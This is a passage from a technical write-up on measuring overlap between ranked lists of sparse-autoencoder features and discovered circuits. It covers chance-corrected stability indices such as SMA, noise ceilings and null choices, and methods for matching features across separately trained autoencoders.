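If two tasks have a J of 0.30, chance is 0.03 and repeats of one task reach only 0.40, the position is 0.73, meaning that the overlap between the tasks is 73% of the way from chance to the ceiling set by the repeats. The repeats must use the same amount of text as the runs in the main comparison, because smaller samples produce noisier rankings and a lower ceiling.

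A simple model connects the ceiling to the noise in the scores. Let V be the variance of the true scores across features, σ² the noise variance for one text, and n the number of texts. The scores from two repeats then have correlation

r = V / (V + σ²/n)

If true scores and noise are normally distributed, the expected shared fraction is P(Z₂ > c | Z₁ > c), where Z₁ and Z₂ are standard normal variables with correlation r, and c is the value that a fraction k/N of scores exceed. For lists of 50 from 1,000 candidates, this gives:

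| Correlation between repeats | Expected shared features | J at that count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 37 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 44 | 0.79 |

Raising the correlation from 0.8 to 0.99 takes about 25 times as much text. Real rankings can do better than the model predicts if a few features score far above the rest.

The model also fits Pandey's comparisons between tasks. From the correlations over all heads, it predicts that two tasks share about 12 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B (Pandey found 13), 18 of 40 in Phi-4 (16 found) and 26 of 51 in Qwen2.5-32B (30 found). The overlap among the top heads is therefore roughly what the agreement across all heads implies, including any agreement due to the size of their output weights. For Qwen2.5-32B, Pandey gives a split-half reliability of 0.87, which corresponds to about 0.93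 for the full data. At that correlation, two repeats of the same task would share about 33 of 51 heads, so the 30 shared between tasks is close to the most we could expect.

#### Measured ceilings for circuits

Much of the published evidence on repeated runs comes from circuit discovery, which looks for a small set of a model's edges that can carry out a task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) tests edge attribution patching, a family of methods that score edges with gradients. The tests cover GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on up to three tasks: matching a verb to its subject, identifying the recipient in a sentence, and predicting a year later than a given one (Greater-Than).

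Méloux and colleagues resampled the original prompts with replacement to draw 100 bootstrap samples, then compared the resulting circuits in pairs. The average Jaccard was 0.56. It was 1.00 for GPT-2 on verb agreement and between 0.33 and 0.69 for the other seven combinations of model and task. They tentatively suggest that a circuit should average above 0.8 to be called stable, which only GPT-2 on verb agreement does. In the noise model above, a Jaccard of 0.8 requires a correlation of about 0.99, so a circuit can fail this test even if the scores are fairly reliable.

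New prompts from the same general source gave a higher average of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. Méloux and colleagues infer that the circuits are more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. But two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size, so sampling noise alone can't explain the gap. Other settings probably differed too. For Llama-3.2-1B on the recipient task, circuits from bootstrap samples disagreed with the full model on 66 percent of prompts, compared with 15 percent for circuits from new prompts. The bootstrap average of 0.56 is therefore a poor ceiling for the other two comparisons.

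Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, control these conditions more closely. For each prompt template, they draw four samples of 1,000 from about 10,000 prompts, run circuit discovery on each sample, and average the six pairwise Jaccard values at every circuit size.

The ceiling depends on the scoring method as well as the data, so low repeatability under one method is not a fixed property of the model. EAP-IG moves the input in small steps from an altered prompt to the original, averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies it by the total change in an activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change during that step. If the gradient is 4 in the first half of the steps and 0 in the second, and the activation rises by 1 only in the second half, EAP-IG gives a score of 2 and their method gives 0. Their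 method's repeat-run overlaps were higher than or about equal to those of EAP-IG, with similar accuracy.

### Which edges could have entered a circuit

Méloux and colleagues also varied several settings together for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits. If those 464 are the real candidates, a uniform null over all edges draws from a pool 70 times too large, which makes the chance count 70 times too low. Any lift calculated over all of a model's edges, as for *Circuit Condensation*, may be inflated for the same reason.

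Some of the selected edges were also much more common than others. About half appeared in at least 10 percent of the circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30 percent. Together with the published frequencies of the top 50 edges, these counts imply that the average circuit has between 57 and 116 edges. Two circuits of 80 edges chosen uniformly at random would share, on average, 0.2 edges if drawn from the whole graph and 14 if drawn from the pool of 464. If two circuits instead included each edge independently at its observed frequency, they would share an average of 18 edges from the top 50 alone.

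Restricting the pool discards real signal when the pool comes from the same circuits whose agreement is being measured. Edges may be absent from all 330 circuits because they do nothing for Greater-Than, and a method that avoids 32,000 irrelevant edges has found some of that signal. If all 330 circuits contained the same 80 edges, the pool would be those 80 edges, and perfect agreement would have a lift of 1.

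The restriction is even worse with only two circuits. Suppose each has k edges, they share m, and the pool contains only the 2k − m edges that appear in either. The expected overlap is then k²/(2k − m). This is never less than m, because (k − m)² cannot be negative, so no pair of circuits can overlap more than expected under this null.

The full graph is a poor pool for random draws if reasons unrelated to the task keep many edges from being selected. Wu and colleagues describe a common selection rule that removes edges with no route to the rest of the circuit, so a random set of edges may not be a possible result. Other edges may score near zero on every task. Some of the most frequent edges in the Greater-Than circuits lead from one large processing block to the next or from a late block to the output, and such edges could matter for many tasks.

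A better pool would be circuits for other tasks, found with the same model and method. A null based on how often those circuits include each edge would preserve the general preference for certain edges, but not agreement specific to Greater-Than. The whole-graph null can still test whether a method finds anything consistent. An overlap above that null but not above the other-task null would suggest that the agreement reflects this general preference.

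#### Circuits of different sizes

Circuit sizes can distort a comparison as much as the choice of candidate pool can. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried 15,840 combinations of reasonable settings for GPT-2 small on the recipient task, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The average Jaccard between circuits was 0.14, about 45 times the uniform chance value of 0.0031 that Mahale uses for the median size of 200 edges.

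The median does not reflect the large circuits, for which chance overlap is much higher. In Mahale's figures, 2,692 circuits have 5,000 or 10,000 edges. Pairs of these circuits make up 13 percent of all pairs and have a chance Jaccard of at least 0.083. They alone raise the average chance value to at least 0.011, so the lift is at most 13. A third of the circuits have only ten edges, and their Jaccard with a circuit of 200 edges cannot exceed 0.05. The average of 0.14 is low partly because of such limits.

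Mahale's main measure compares real circuits with random circuits of the same sizes. A fixed rule turns each circuit into a statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and how many components are involved. The flip rate is the probability that two circuits produce different statements. Across all sizes, it was 0.73 for the real circuits and 0.68 for the random ones, so the real circuits appeared less consistent than chance.

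The order reverses when circuits are compared only with others of the same size, with a flip rate of 0.27 for real circuits and 0.42 for random ones. Random circuits of 1,000 edges or more touch every component, so they all produce the same statement, which lowers the random flip rate. A fair baseline therefore requires comparing circuits within each size, not just matching the overall distribution of sizes. The random circuits are still drawn from the whole graph, so this null does not test whether real circuits agree more than a general preference for certain edges would produce.

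#### Repeats within and between conditions

Repeated runs can also show whether two conditions lead to different circuits. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a copying task in which a sequence such as A B C D appears once, then A B C appears again, and the model must predict D. They chose tokens from four bands of training-data frequency and added a control that sampled from all frequencies. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 15 circuits per model.

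The 15 circuits, three from each of five conditions, form 15 pairs within a condition and 90 pairs between conditions. If token frequency has no effect, the average overlap should be about the same in both groups of pairs. A permutation test shuffles the condition labels over the circuits and recalculates the difference between the averages. There are about 1.4 million ways to divide 15 circuits into five groups of three, which is more than enough for the test. With only two conditions, three extractions per condition would be too few, because there would be ten ways to divide the circuits and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.1.

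Makou and colleagues report that circuits differ both between bands and across repeated extractions within one band. Circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger, which lowers Jaccard between bands even when one circuit contains the other. Measuring containment, or comparing against random circuits of the same sizes, would help separate this size effect from a real change in edges.

Even a real change in edges would not show that the model uses a different mechanism. Edges found for one frequency band improved performance on the others, and in the four larger models the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance. To check their method, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two different rules that relied on different components. The method detected differences in both structure and function in the six models where direct tests had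 confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Repeats within a condition therefore provide a baseline for differences in structure, but claims about mechanisms need tests of what the circuits do.

### Lists drawn from the same data

Two runs on the same text can agree because they share noise. For example, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* compiles three top-100 lists, ranking features by the standardised difference in mean activation, by how well a feature separates reasoning from other text, and by how much more often it fires on reasoning text. A feature that happens to fire strongly on the sampled reasoning texts can rise on all three lists. Shuffling the labels once and recalculating all three rankings would show how much overlap the shared data produces on its own.

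The study also requires every feature to pass the same three thresholds before any ranking. If 130 features pass, two random lists of 100 from that pool share about 77 features on average, for a J of about 0.62. The actual number of passing features may be close to 130, because two of the lists have the same mean difference (0.830) and the same mean separation score (0.667), as they would if few features beyond the top 100 had passed. For Gemma-2-9B, one candidate list contains only 78 features, probably because no others qualified. If so, all three rankings would have to select the same 78 features. "Substantial" overlap is therefore weak evidence that the choice of score doesn't matter.

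Attribution graphs, which show the features that influence a model's answer to one prompt, raise a similar problem. Birardi and Paulo's graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" has 1,182 features from a dictionary of about 2.5 million. Two random sets of that size would share 0.6 features on average. The graphs for almost any two prompts that mention Dallas should share more than this, because features for the word itself can appear in both.

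A comparison of graphs for reworded prompts therefore needs a chance baseline that keeps the shared words. The researcher could ask an unrelated question about Dallas to measure how much overlap comes from the name, or keep the sentence and change the city to measure how much comes from the wording. Random features matched by layer don't account for either source of overlap, so even a tiny p-value against them would not show that the model used the same reasoning for both versions.

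Rewording the prompts can also remove most of the overlap. Wu and colleagues found circuits for individual prompts in a verb agreement task on GPT-2 small, and the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. High overlap among prompts from one template may therefore not extend to another version of the same task. Two runs that mix the templates in the same proportions can still agree, because both average over the same two circuits.

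*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares graphs at neighbouring layers for the same prompt and finds a Jaccard similarity of about 0.9 from the intermediate layers onward. These graphs share every word of the prompt and probably most of their candidate features. Comparing them with graphs for a different concept on the same prompt would show how much of the 0.9 is specific to the concept under study.

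### Choosing a null

The choice of null depends on which explanation for the overlap the researcher wants to rule out. Comparisons between separately trained SAEs also need a baseline for how features are paired.

| Question | Suitable null or reference |
|---|---|
| Do the lists share more than random selections from the pool? | Uniform null |
| Do the lists agree beyond a preference for the same layers? | Shuffle within layers |
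| Do they agree beyond a preference for features that fire often? | Shuffle within firing-frequency bands |
| Could a few shared clusters explain the overlap? | Shuffle whole clusters of equal size |
| Do the runs choose the same members of their shared clusters? | Shuffle members within clusters |
| Do both runs respond to a difference between the labelled texts? | Shuffle the labels and rank again |
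| Does the overlap come from using the same texts? | Shuffle the labels identically in both runs and rank again |
| Is the agreement specific to the task? | Lists from several unrelated tasks |
| Does the agreement depend on training? | Two runs on an untrained model |
| Do circuits of varying sizes agree? | Random circuits, compared separately at each size |
| Do two conditions select different items? | Shuffle condition labels over repeated runs |
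| Is the overlap as high as the noise allows? | Repeats on fresh text with the same sample size |

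## Overlap measures that count similar features as shared

Changing the chance baseline still leaves near-duplicates counted as different features. Some measures instead count a feature as shared if the other list contains a close substitute. Statisticians developed most of them for lists of genes, because the expression levels of genes in the same biological process tend to rise and fall together.

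### Credit for similarity without a chance correction

Zucknick, Richardson and Stronach (2008), in *Comparing the Characteristics of Gene Expression Profiles*, resampled five cancer datasets and compared the sets of genes that different methods used to tell two classes of samples apart. Their version of Jaccard, which Bommert and Rahnenführer call SMZ, adds a bonus for correlated genes. For lists of lengths n₁ and n₂ that share m items,

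SMZ = (m + C₁₂ + C₂₁) / (n₁ + n₂ − m)

C₁₂ is the sum of the absolute correlations between every item on list 1 and every item that appears only on list 2, ignoring any below a threshold θ, divided by n₂. C₂₁ is the same with the lists exchanged.

The division makes the bonus small when clusters are small compared with the list. In the running example, suppose members of a cluster are almost perfectly correlated, and two runs pick the same 50 clusters but each run independently picks a random member of each cluster. The two lists share five features on average, and the other 45 pairs of substitutes add 45/50 = 0.9 in each direction. SMZ is then (5 + 1.8)/95 = 0.07, although the lists have the same content. Disjoint lists can score 1 only if every feature on one is perfectly correlated with every feature on the other.

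SMZ is also not corrected for chance. Two random lists of 50 from the 1,000 candidates score about 0.03, and two random lists of 500 score about 0.34, so a study could raise its SMZ just by keeping more features.

### Many features matched to one

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluating reproducibility of differential expression discoveries in microarray studies*, corrected for chance. They compared lists of genes whose activity differs between patients and healthy people. For each of three diseases, lists from different studies had extremely low plain overlap, but could score rather high once correlated genes counted. Their normalised score is

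nPOGR₁₂ = (K + O₁₂ − E) / (n₁ − E)

where K is the number of genes that are on both lists and change in the same direction. O₁₂ is the number of genes found only on list 1 that have a significant positive correlation with at least one gene on list 2, and E is the value of K + O₁₂ expected by chance. Exchanging the lists gives a second score, which may differ. Yu and colleagues later combined the two for lists of equal length, and Bommert and Rahnenführer generalised the result to any lengths and any similarity measure under the name SMY.

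All of these scores allow many features to match the same partner. Suppose one run keeps nine members from each of five clusters, 45 features in all, and the other keeps only the tenth member of each, five in all. Every feature on either list has a substitute on the other, so SMY gives the maximum score of 1, even though one list is nine times as long as the other and highly redundant.

### The SMA family

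Bommert and Rahnenführer's own measure, SMA, limits the credit for substitutes:

SMA = (m + Adj − E) / (√(n₁n₂) − E)

Adj is the credit for similar features that are not identical, and E is the expected value of m + Adj for random lists of the same lengths. With more than two runs, SMA is the average over all pairs of runs. If no two candidates are similar, Adj is zero and SMA equals SMU, the chance-corrected index for plain overlap. For the lists of 45 and 5 features, SMA is about 0.24.

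There are four ways to calculate Adj, all of which use only the features that appear on one list and not the other:

- **MBM** (maximum bipartite matching) finds the largest number of pairs that can be formed with one feature from each list, where each pair has a similarity of at least θ and no feature is used twice.
- **Greedy** takes the most similar pair, removes both features, and repeats until no pair reaches θ.
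- **Count** counts the features on each list that have at least one substitute on the other, and takes the smaller of the two counts.
- **Mean** works like Count, but each feature adds its average similarity to its substitutes instead of 1.

Two small cases show how they differ when θ = 0.9. In the first, one list contains x₁ and x₂, and the other contains y₁ and y₂. The similarities are 0.95 for x₁ and y₁, 0.90 for x₁ and y₂, and 0.92 for x₂ and y₁, while x₂ and y₂ are unrelated. In the second, clusters A and B have ten features each. One run keeps nine features from A and one from B, and the other run keeps the rest. Any two features in the same cluster have a similarity of 0.95.

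| Adjustment | Four features | Two lopsided clusters |
|---|---|---|
| MBM | 2 | 2 |
| Greedy | 1 | 2 |
| Count | 2 | 10 |
| Mean | 1.84 | 9.5 |

Greedy pairs x₁ with y₁ and leaves x₂ and y₂ unpaired, while MBM pairs x₁ with y₂ and x₂ with y₁. In the second case, Count gives full credit because every feature has a substitute on the other list. With 1,000 candidates, SMA is 1 under Count but 0.12 under MBM. Count caps the total credit but does not require one-to-one pairing within each cluster.

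#### Estimating the chance score

E has no general formula because it depends on which candidates are similar, so Bommert and Rahnenführer estimate it by Monte Carlo simulation. They draw two random lists of the observed lengths, with every candidate equally likely to be chosen, and calculate m + Adj. They repeat this 10,000 times and average the results.

Fewer draws are often enough. In the clustered example, m + Adj has a standard deviation of about 2.9 under MBM, so 1,000 draws would estimate E to within about 0.1 features.

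### How well the variants have been tested

Bommert and Rahnenführer first compared the measures on all 16,384 possible pairs of subsets of seven features. The features formed one group of three and two groups of two, with similarities of 0.95 within groups and 0.1 between them. SMZ differed strongly from all the other measures. The four SMA variants gave almost identical values. SMY was often higher for pairs that scored well, because it matched several features to the same one.

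This test could not have shown Count's weakness. Count exceeds MBM only when at least two groups are lopsided in opposite directions, as in the example with clusters A and B. A group of two cannot be lopsided if each list has a member that the other lacks, so only the group of three can be lopsided. Count, Greedy and MBM must therefore agree on all 16,384 pairs.

The second test used sets of features selected from four real datasets, with absolute correlation as the similarity and θ = 0.9. SMY and the four SMA variants again behaved almost identically. SMU was closer to them than in the first test because the real data had fewer similar features. SMU and SMZ took less than a second to compute, while MBM, Greedy and Mean were too slow on the large datasets. Bommert and Rahnenführer therefore recommend Count. Their results support this choice for data like theirs, but Count can go wrong when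 the selected sets include many members of some clusters and few of others, which may happen when a ranking scores SAE features one at a time.

In *Employing an Adjusted Stability Measure for Multi-Criteria Model Fitting on Data Sets*, Bommert, Rahnenführer and Lang (2021) used a later simulation to test whether the adjustment is useful in practice. They generated data sets with 100 observations and 200, 2,000 or 10,000 features. The features came in blocks of 1, 5, 15 or 25, with a correlation of 0.95 within a block, and the outcome depended on five features from different blocks. They then chose the size of a regression model by its accuracy and by the stability of its features across ten fits.

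Measuring stability with SMA (the Count version) instead of SMU produced models with far fewer irrelevant or redundant features. Accuracy was about the same, though the models missed slightly more of the relevant features. The benefit appeared with blocks of five when there were 200 features, but required blocks of 15 with 2,000 features and blocks of 25 with 10,000. The adjustment therefore seems to matter most when each feature's substitutes make up a large part of the pool. The simulation gave SMA the true blocks, which a researcher working with an SAE would have to estimate.

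### SMA in the running example

When the clusters are separate, as they are here, MBM does not need a matching algorithm. Suppose a cluster has a members on the first list and b on the second, with c features on both lists. The c shared features count directly, and the rest form min(a − c, b − c) pairs, so the cluster contributes min(a, b). Summing over all clusters gives m + Adj.

For random lists of 50, a given cluster has at least one member on a list with probability 0.403, at least two with probability 0.085 and at least three with probability 0.011. The expected value of min(a, b) is the sum of the squares of these probabilities, including the negligible ones for four or more:

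E ≈ 100 × (0.403² + 0.085² + 0.011²) ≈ 17.0

Counting members of the same cluster as shared therefore raises the chance overlap from 2.5 features to 17. With Count it is about 18.4, and with SMY about 19.4. Without a correction, two random lists would seem to share a third of their features, and putting 17 into the Jaccard formula would give 0.20 instead of 0.026.

SMA subtracts this amount, but its zero point is right only for runs that select features uniformly at random. The table uses MBM:

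| Two runs | m + Adj | SMA |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random features each | 17.0 on average | 0 |
| The same 50 clusters, a random member of each | 50 | 1.00 |
| 50 clusters chosen independently, a random member of each | 25 on average | 0.24 |
| Five whole clusters chosen independently | 2.5 on average | −0.44 |
| Five whole clusters each, two in common | 20 | 0.09 |

SMA finds full agreement in the substitution case, where Kuncheva's index would be only 0.05. But unrelated runs that take one feature per cluster also score well above zero. Each of these runs covers 50 clusters with its 50 features, while a uniformly random list of 50 covers only about 40 because some features fall in the same cluster. The unrelated runs therefore share more clusters than random lists do. If a researcher tested their overlap against uniformly random lists, more than 80 percent of the unrelated pairs would be significant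 at the 5 percent level.

Joint entry causes the opposite error. When two runs each select five whole clusters, any cluster they share is shared completely, so there are no substitutes to count and unrelated runs score far below zero. Two runs with two of their five clusters in common score only 0.09, even though independent runs share that many in 1.9 percent of cases.

SMA does not correct for concentration either. In the earlier example of a dictionary with 32,768 features, each run filled 40 of its 50 places from the same 100 features. If there are no near-duplicates, two unrelated runs have an average SMA of 0.32. If the whole dictionary consists of clusters of ten near-duplicates, and those 100 features make up ten of the clusters, the average rises to about 0.63.

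The formula can stay the same if the random lists come from a more realistic null. A researcher could shuffle whole clusters, shuffle features within bands of firing frequency, or shuffle the text labels and rank again. E would then be the average m + Adj from those lists. For runs that take one member per cluster, E would be 25 and unrelated runs would score zero on average. For runs that take whole clusters, E would be 2.5, and two runs that share two of their five clusters would score 0.37 instead of 0.09.

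### Choosing a similarity for SAE features

For two runs on the same SAE, the simplest similarity measure is the cosine between the features' decoder directions. Negative cosines should count as zero, because two features with opposite decoder directions push the model's activations in opposite ways and so are not substitutes. Bommert and Rahnenführer use the absolute value of the correlation between features, but an absolute cosine would be a poor choice here because it would count such features as similar.

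Similarity can also be measured by co-activation, such as the correlation between two features' activations over many tokens. This can give a different result from decoder cosine for the same pair. In the earlier example of feature absorption, the "short" and "starts with S" features have low co-activation, but their decoder directions may be fairly similar, so decoder cosine is more likely to detect this kind of substitution. Co-activation is better at finding features that rise and fall together in a ranking. It should be measured on text not used for ranking, so that a few unusual passages cannot both raise two features' scores and make them look similar.

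The threshold θ determines how different two features can be and still count as the same. If two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.9, 81 percent of the squared length of one lies along the other. At 0.7 the figure is 49 percent. The main risk at these levels is that features with related but distinct meanings will count as the same. Chance matches are a smaller concern, since cosines between random directions in a 768-dimensional space have a standard deviation of only 0.036.

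Lowering θ makes the clusters larger, which raises the chance score and leaves less room for evidence of agreement. For two random lists of 50 from 1,000 candidates, with MBM:

| Features per cluster | Chance value of m + Adj | Jaccard at that count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 24.6 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 33.4 | 0.50 |

If θ is so low that all candidates count as similar, every pair of lists gets full credit, so E equals 50 and SMA is undefined. Fixing θ before looking at the overlap, or reporting SMA at several thresholds, prevents a researcher from choosing the threshold that gives the best result.

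A hard threshold also counts a cosine just above θ as a perfect match, while the Mean variant gives partial credit. If the substitutes in the running example have a similarity of 0.8 and θ is below that, two runs that pick the same 50 clusters have an SMA of 0.74 under Mean, compared with 1 under the other three variants.

In practice, similar features seldom form separate clusters. Two features can each have a cosine of 0.8 with a third but only 0.28 with each other. MBM handles this because it counts only pairs that pass the threshold. It needs only the similarities between features on the two lists (2,500 cosines for lists of 50), not those across the whole dictionary.

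Features can instead be grouped before ranking, but this is more vulnerable to chains of similar features. Sunny links every pair of features whose correlation passes a threshold and treats all connected features as one cluster, even if those at opposite ends of a chain are dissimilar. This kind of grouping may also discard useful information. When Sunny kept one feature per cluster, a linear regression explained 87% of the variance in one of the molecule's angles, down from 93% with all features.

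### Similarity in ranked comparisons

SMA ignores the order of the features. Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, add similarity to Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders. Their version weights each such pair by the distance between its items:

K_D = Σ D_ij, summed over all pairs i, j in opposite orders

D_ij is close to zero for near-duplicates, so swapping two of them at ranks 1 and 2 adds almost nothing to the distance. There is also a version of Spearman's footrule, a measure based on how far each item moves. The two distances are provably within a factor of three of each other, and both can give extra weight to important items and to the top of the ranking.

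However, these distances do not handle substitution well when the near-duplicates are far apart in the ranking. Suppose one run ranks three features A, M, A′ and the other ranks them A′, M, A, where A and A′ are near-duplicates and M is unrelated to both, at a distance of 1. Swapping A and A′ adds little to the distance between the rankings, but it also reverses M's order relative to each of them, which adds 2. The total is the largest possible for these three features, although the two rankings have almost the same content at every position. The footrule version also gives about 2. Kumar and Vassilvitskii's experiments on web search data tested item and position weights, but not item similarity.

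Neither distance has a chance correction in their paper, but the correction for K_D is simple. In a random ranking, each pair has a probability of 1/2 of being in the opposite order, so the expected K_D is half the sum of D_ij over all pairs. The index

1 − 2K_D / Σ D_ij

is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for a complete reversal. The three-feature example is a complete reversal and so scores −1, which means that correcting for chance does not solve the problem with distant substitutes.

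Other work combines only some of the desired properties. *Rank Aggregation for Similar Items* (Sculley, 2007) extends methods for merging several rankings into one so that they account for similarity between items. *AWmeta Empowers Adaptively Weighted Transcriptomic Meta-Analysis* compares ranked gene lists using a score that gives more weight to the top ranks and has a chance correction of the same form as Kuncheva's, but the score counts only identical genes as shared.

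RBO could be extended by applying the MBM count at every depth. For separate clusters, let S_d be the sum of min(a, b) over all clusters, where a and b are the numbers of members in the first d places of the two rankings. The extended score is

(1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × S_d/d

Two runs that rank the same clusters in the same order, but each represent every cluster by a random member, would score 1 instead of about 0.10. The three-feature example would also score 1. Under uniform random ranking at p = 0.9, the chance value for 1,000 candidates in 100 clusters of ten rises from 0.01 to about 0.09. As with SMA, this uniform value would be wrong for rankings in which members of a cluster move together, so the baseline should come from shuffles that keep each cluster's members together.

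## How features are matched between separately trained autoencoders

Measures such as SMA give credit for near-duplicates, but they still use feature numbers to identify identical items. SAEs trained from different seeds don't share a numbering, so the overlap of their top-k lists is undefined until a researcher pairs their features. The researcher must choose a similarity measure for features and a rule for turning a table of similarities into pairs. A match is meaningful only if its similarity is higher than unrelated features would reach by chance.

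### Pairing rules on a small example

Take one SAE with features F1 to F4 and another with features G1 to G4. The table gives the cosine between their decoder directions.

| | G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| F2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| F3 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| F4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature with the feature in the other SAE that has the highest cosine similarity to it. F1 is matched to G1, F2 and F3 are both matched to G2, and F4 is matched to G4. Every feature gets a partner, even if the match is poor, so researchers add a threshold, often 0.7. Three of the four F features pass it. The match rate is different for the G features, because only G1 and G2 have a neighbour above 0.7.

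The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total cosine. Here, matching F2 to G2 and F3 to G3 gives 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10, while matching F3 to G2 and F2 to G3 gives 0.80 + 0.60 = 1.40. The algorithm therefore chooses the second option, although F2 and G2 are each other's nearest neighbours. The total over all four pairs is 2.50, and only two pairs pass the threshold.

Four features allow 24 assignments, but 20 features allow more than 10¹⁸. To avoid trying them all, the algorithm gives each feature a number so that the two numbers in any pair add up to at least that pair's cosine. No assignment's total can then exceed the sum of all the numbers. The algorithm adjusts the numbers until it can build a complete assignment from pairs whose numbers add up to exactly their cosine. In the example, the numbers 0.50, 0.50, 0.40 and 0 for the F features and 0.45, 0.40, 0.10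 and 0.15 for the G features meet these conditions. They sum to 2.50, so no assignment can have a higher total.

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows, and count a feature as shared only if both assignments give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Suppose the encoder cosines equal those in the table except that F2 has 0.85 with G2 and 0.20 with G3, while F3 has 0.60 with G2 and 0.40 with G3. The encoder assignment then pairs F2 with G2 and F3 with G3, unlike the decoder assignment, so only F1 counts as shared.

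| Rule | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | Matched at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | G1 | G2 | G2 | G4 | 3 of 4 |
| Hungarian, decoder only | G1 | G3 | G2 | G4 | 2 of 4 |
| Encoder and decoder agree | G1 | none | none | none | 1 of 4 |

The rules differ much less on real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of matched features when they replaced their rule with nearest neighbours, because most features' Hungarian partner was also their nearest neighbour. Where the encoder and decoder assignments disagreed, both cosines were usually low, so the threshold alone would have removed most of those pairs. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) checked the 50 most important features in GPT-2 SAEs and found that one-to-one matching changed the share with a partner by less than 0.3 percentage points. The rules should differ more when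 near-duplicates are common or when the SAEs have different sizes. For example, a one-to-one assignment between SAEs with 1,000 and 4,000 features leaves at least 3,000 features without a partner.

A high match rate is also less informative if the SAEs were not initialized independently. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Good matches between two of those SAEs may therefore be partly due to the shared seed.

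The overlap between top-k lists can depend on whether the researcher matches the whole dictionaries or only the listed features. Suppose one run's top two features are F1 and F2, and the other's are G1 and G2. The Hungarian assignment over all eight features pairs F2 with G3, which is not on the second list, so the lists share one feature. An assignment restricted to the listed features pairs F2 with G2, so the lists share two. Matching the whole dictionaries first has the advantage that the pairs do not depend on the rankings being compared.

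#### PW-MCC

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a single score for how well two dictionaries agree, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two SAEs with n features each,

PW-MCC = (1/n) × max Σ |cos(fᵢ, gⱼ)|

where the sum runs over the n pairs of a one-to-one assignment and the maximum is over all such assignments. It needs no threshold. In the example it is 2.50/4, or about 0.63, while the average nearest-neighbour cosine is 0.70.

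The absolute value in PW-MCC comes from independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals in which the sign of a component is arbitrary. Because of the absolute value, PW-MCC counts two features with opposite decoder directions as a perfect match, even though one cannot replace the other.

PW-MCC is an average, so it also does not determine the match rate. If the score is 0.80, every pair could have a cosine of 0.80, and all of them would pass a threshold of 0.7. Alternatively, 80 percent of the pairs could have a cosine of 1 and the rest a cosine of 0, and only 80 percent would pass.

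### Dividing a feature among several partners

One-to-one matching cannot represent a split feature. If one SAE has a feature for words that start with L and another has separate features for "l" and "L", one-to-one matching can pair the general feature with only one of them. Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport instead, which can divide a feature among several matches.

Each feature's weight is its share of the total energy in its SAE, where a feature's energy is its average squared activation. A transport plan sets how much weight moves from each feature in SAE F to each feature in SAE G. It must move all of each F feature's weight, and each G feature must receive a total equal to its own weight. Each unit of weight moved between two features with similarity s adds 2(1 − s) to the plan's total, and the best plan has the lowest total.

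Suppose F1 to F4 have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and so do G1 to G4. With the decoder cosines above, the plan with the lowest total cost moves all of F1's weight to G1 and all of F4's to G4. G2 receives 0.2 from F3 and 0.1 from F2, and F2's remaining 0.2 goes to G3. A third of F2 therefore corresponds to G2 and two thirds to G3. The total cost is 0.47, where 0 would mean that all weight moves between identical directions.

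The division has a clear meaning for an isolated split. Suppose a feature in one SAE has two children in the other SAE, both with the parent's decoder direction, and each child fires on a different part of the parent's tokens. If the children carry 64 and 36 percent of the parent's energy, any valid plan divides the parent's weight in those proportions. Suvorikova and colleagues mostly measure similarity by co-activation, the average product of two features' activations divided by the square root of the product of their average squares. Each child's co-activation with the parent is the square root of its share, which gives 0.8 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 would keep the larger child and discard the smaller, although together they reproduce the parent exactly.

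A similar result holds for absorption. If a separate "short" feature absorbs 2 percent of the energy of a "starts with S" feature, the best plan sends 2 percent of the "starts with S" feature's weight to the "short" feature. Both results assume that no other features compete for the weight. In a whole dictionary they do compete, so a 2 percent share could have other causes.

The shares also depend on which feature's total weight they are measured against. Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 features on a tiny language model for children's stories. Feature 21 in one SAE and feature 13 in another both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about family, the plan assigned 98.75 percent of feature 21's weight to feature 13, but that was only 54.76 percent of feature 13's weight. The ratio of these percentages implies that feature 13 had 1.8 times as much weight as feature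 21, so feature 21 could have supplied at most 55 percent of it.

#### The entropy penalty

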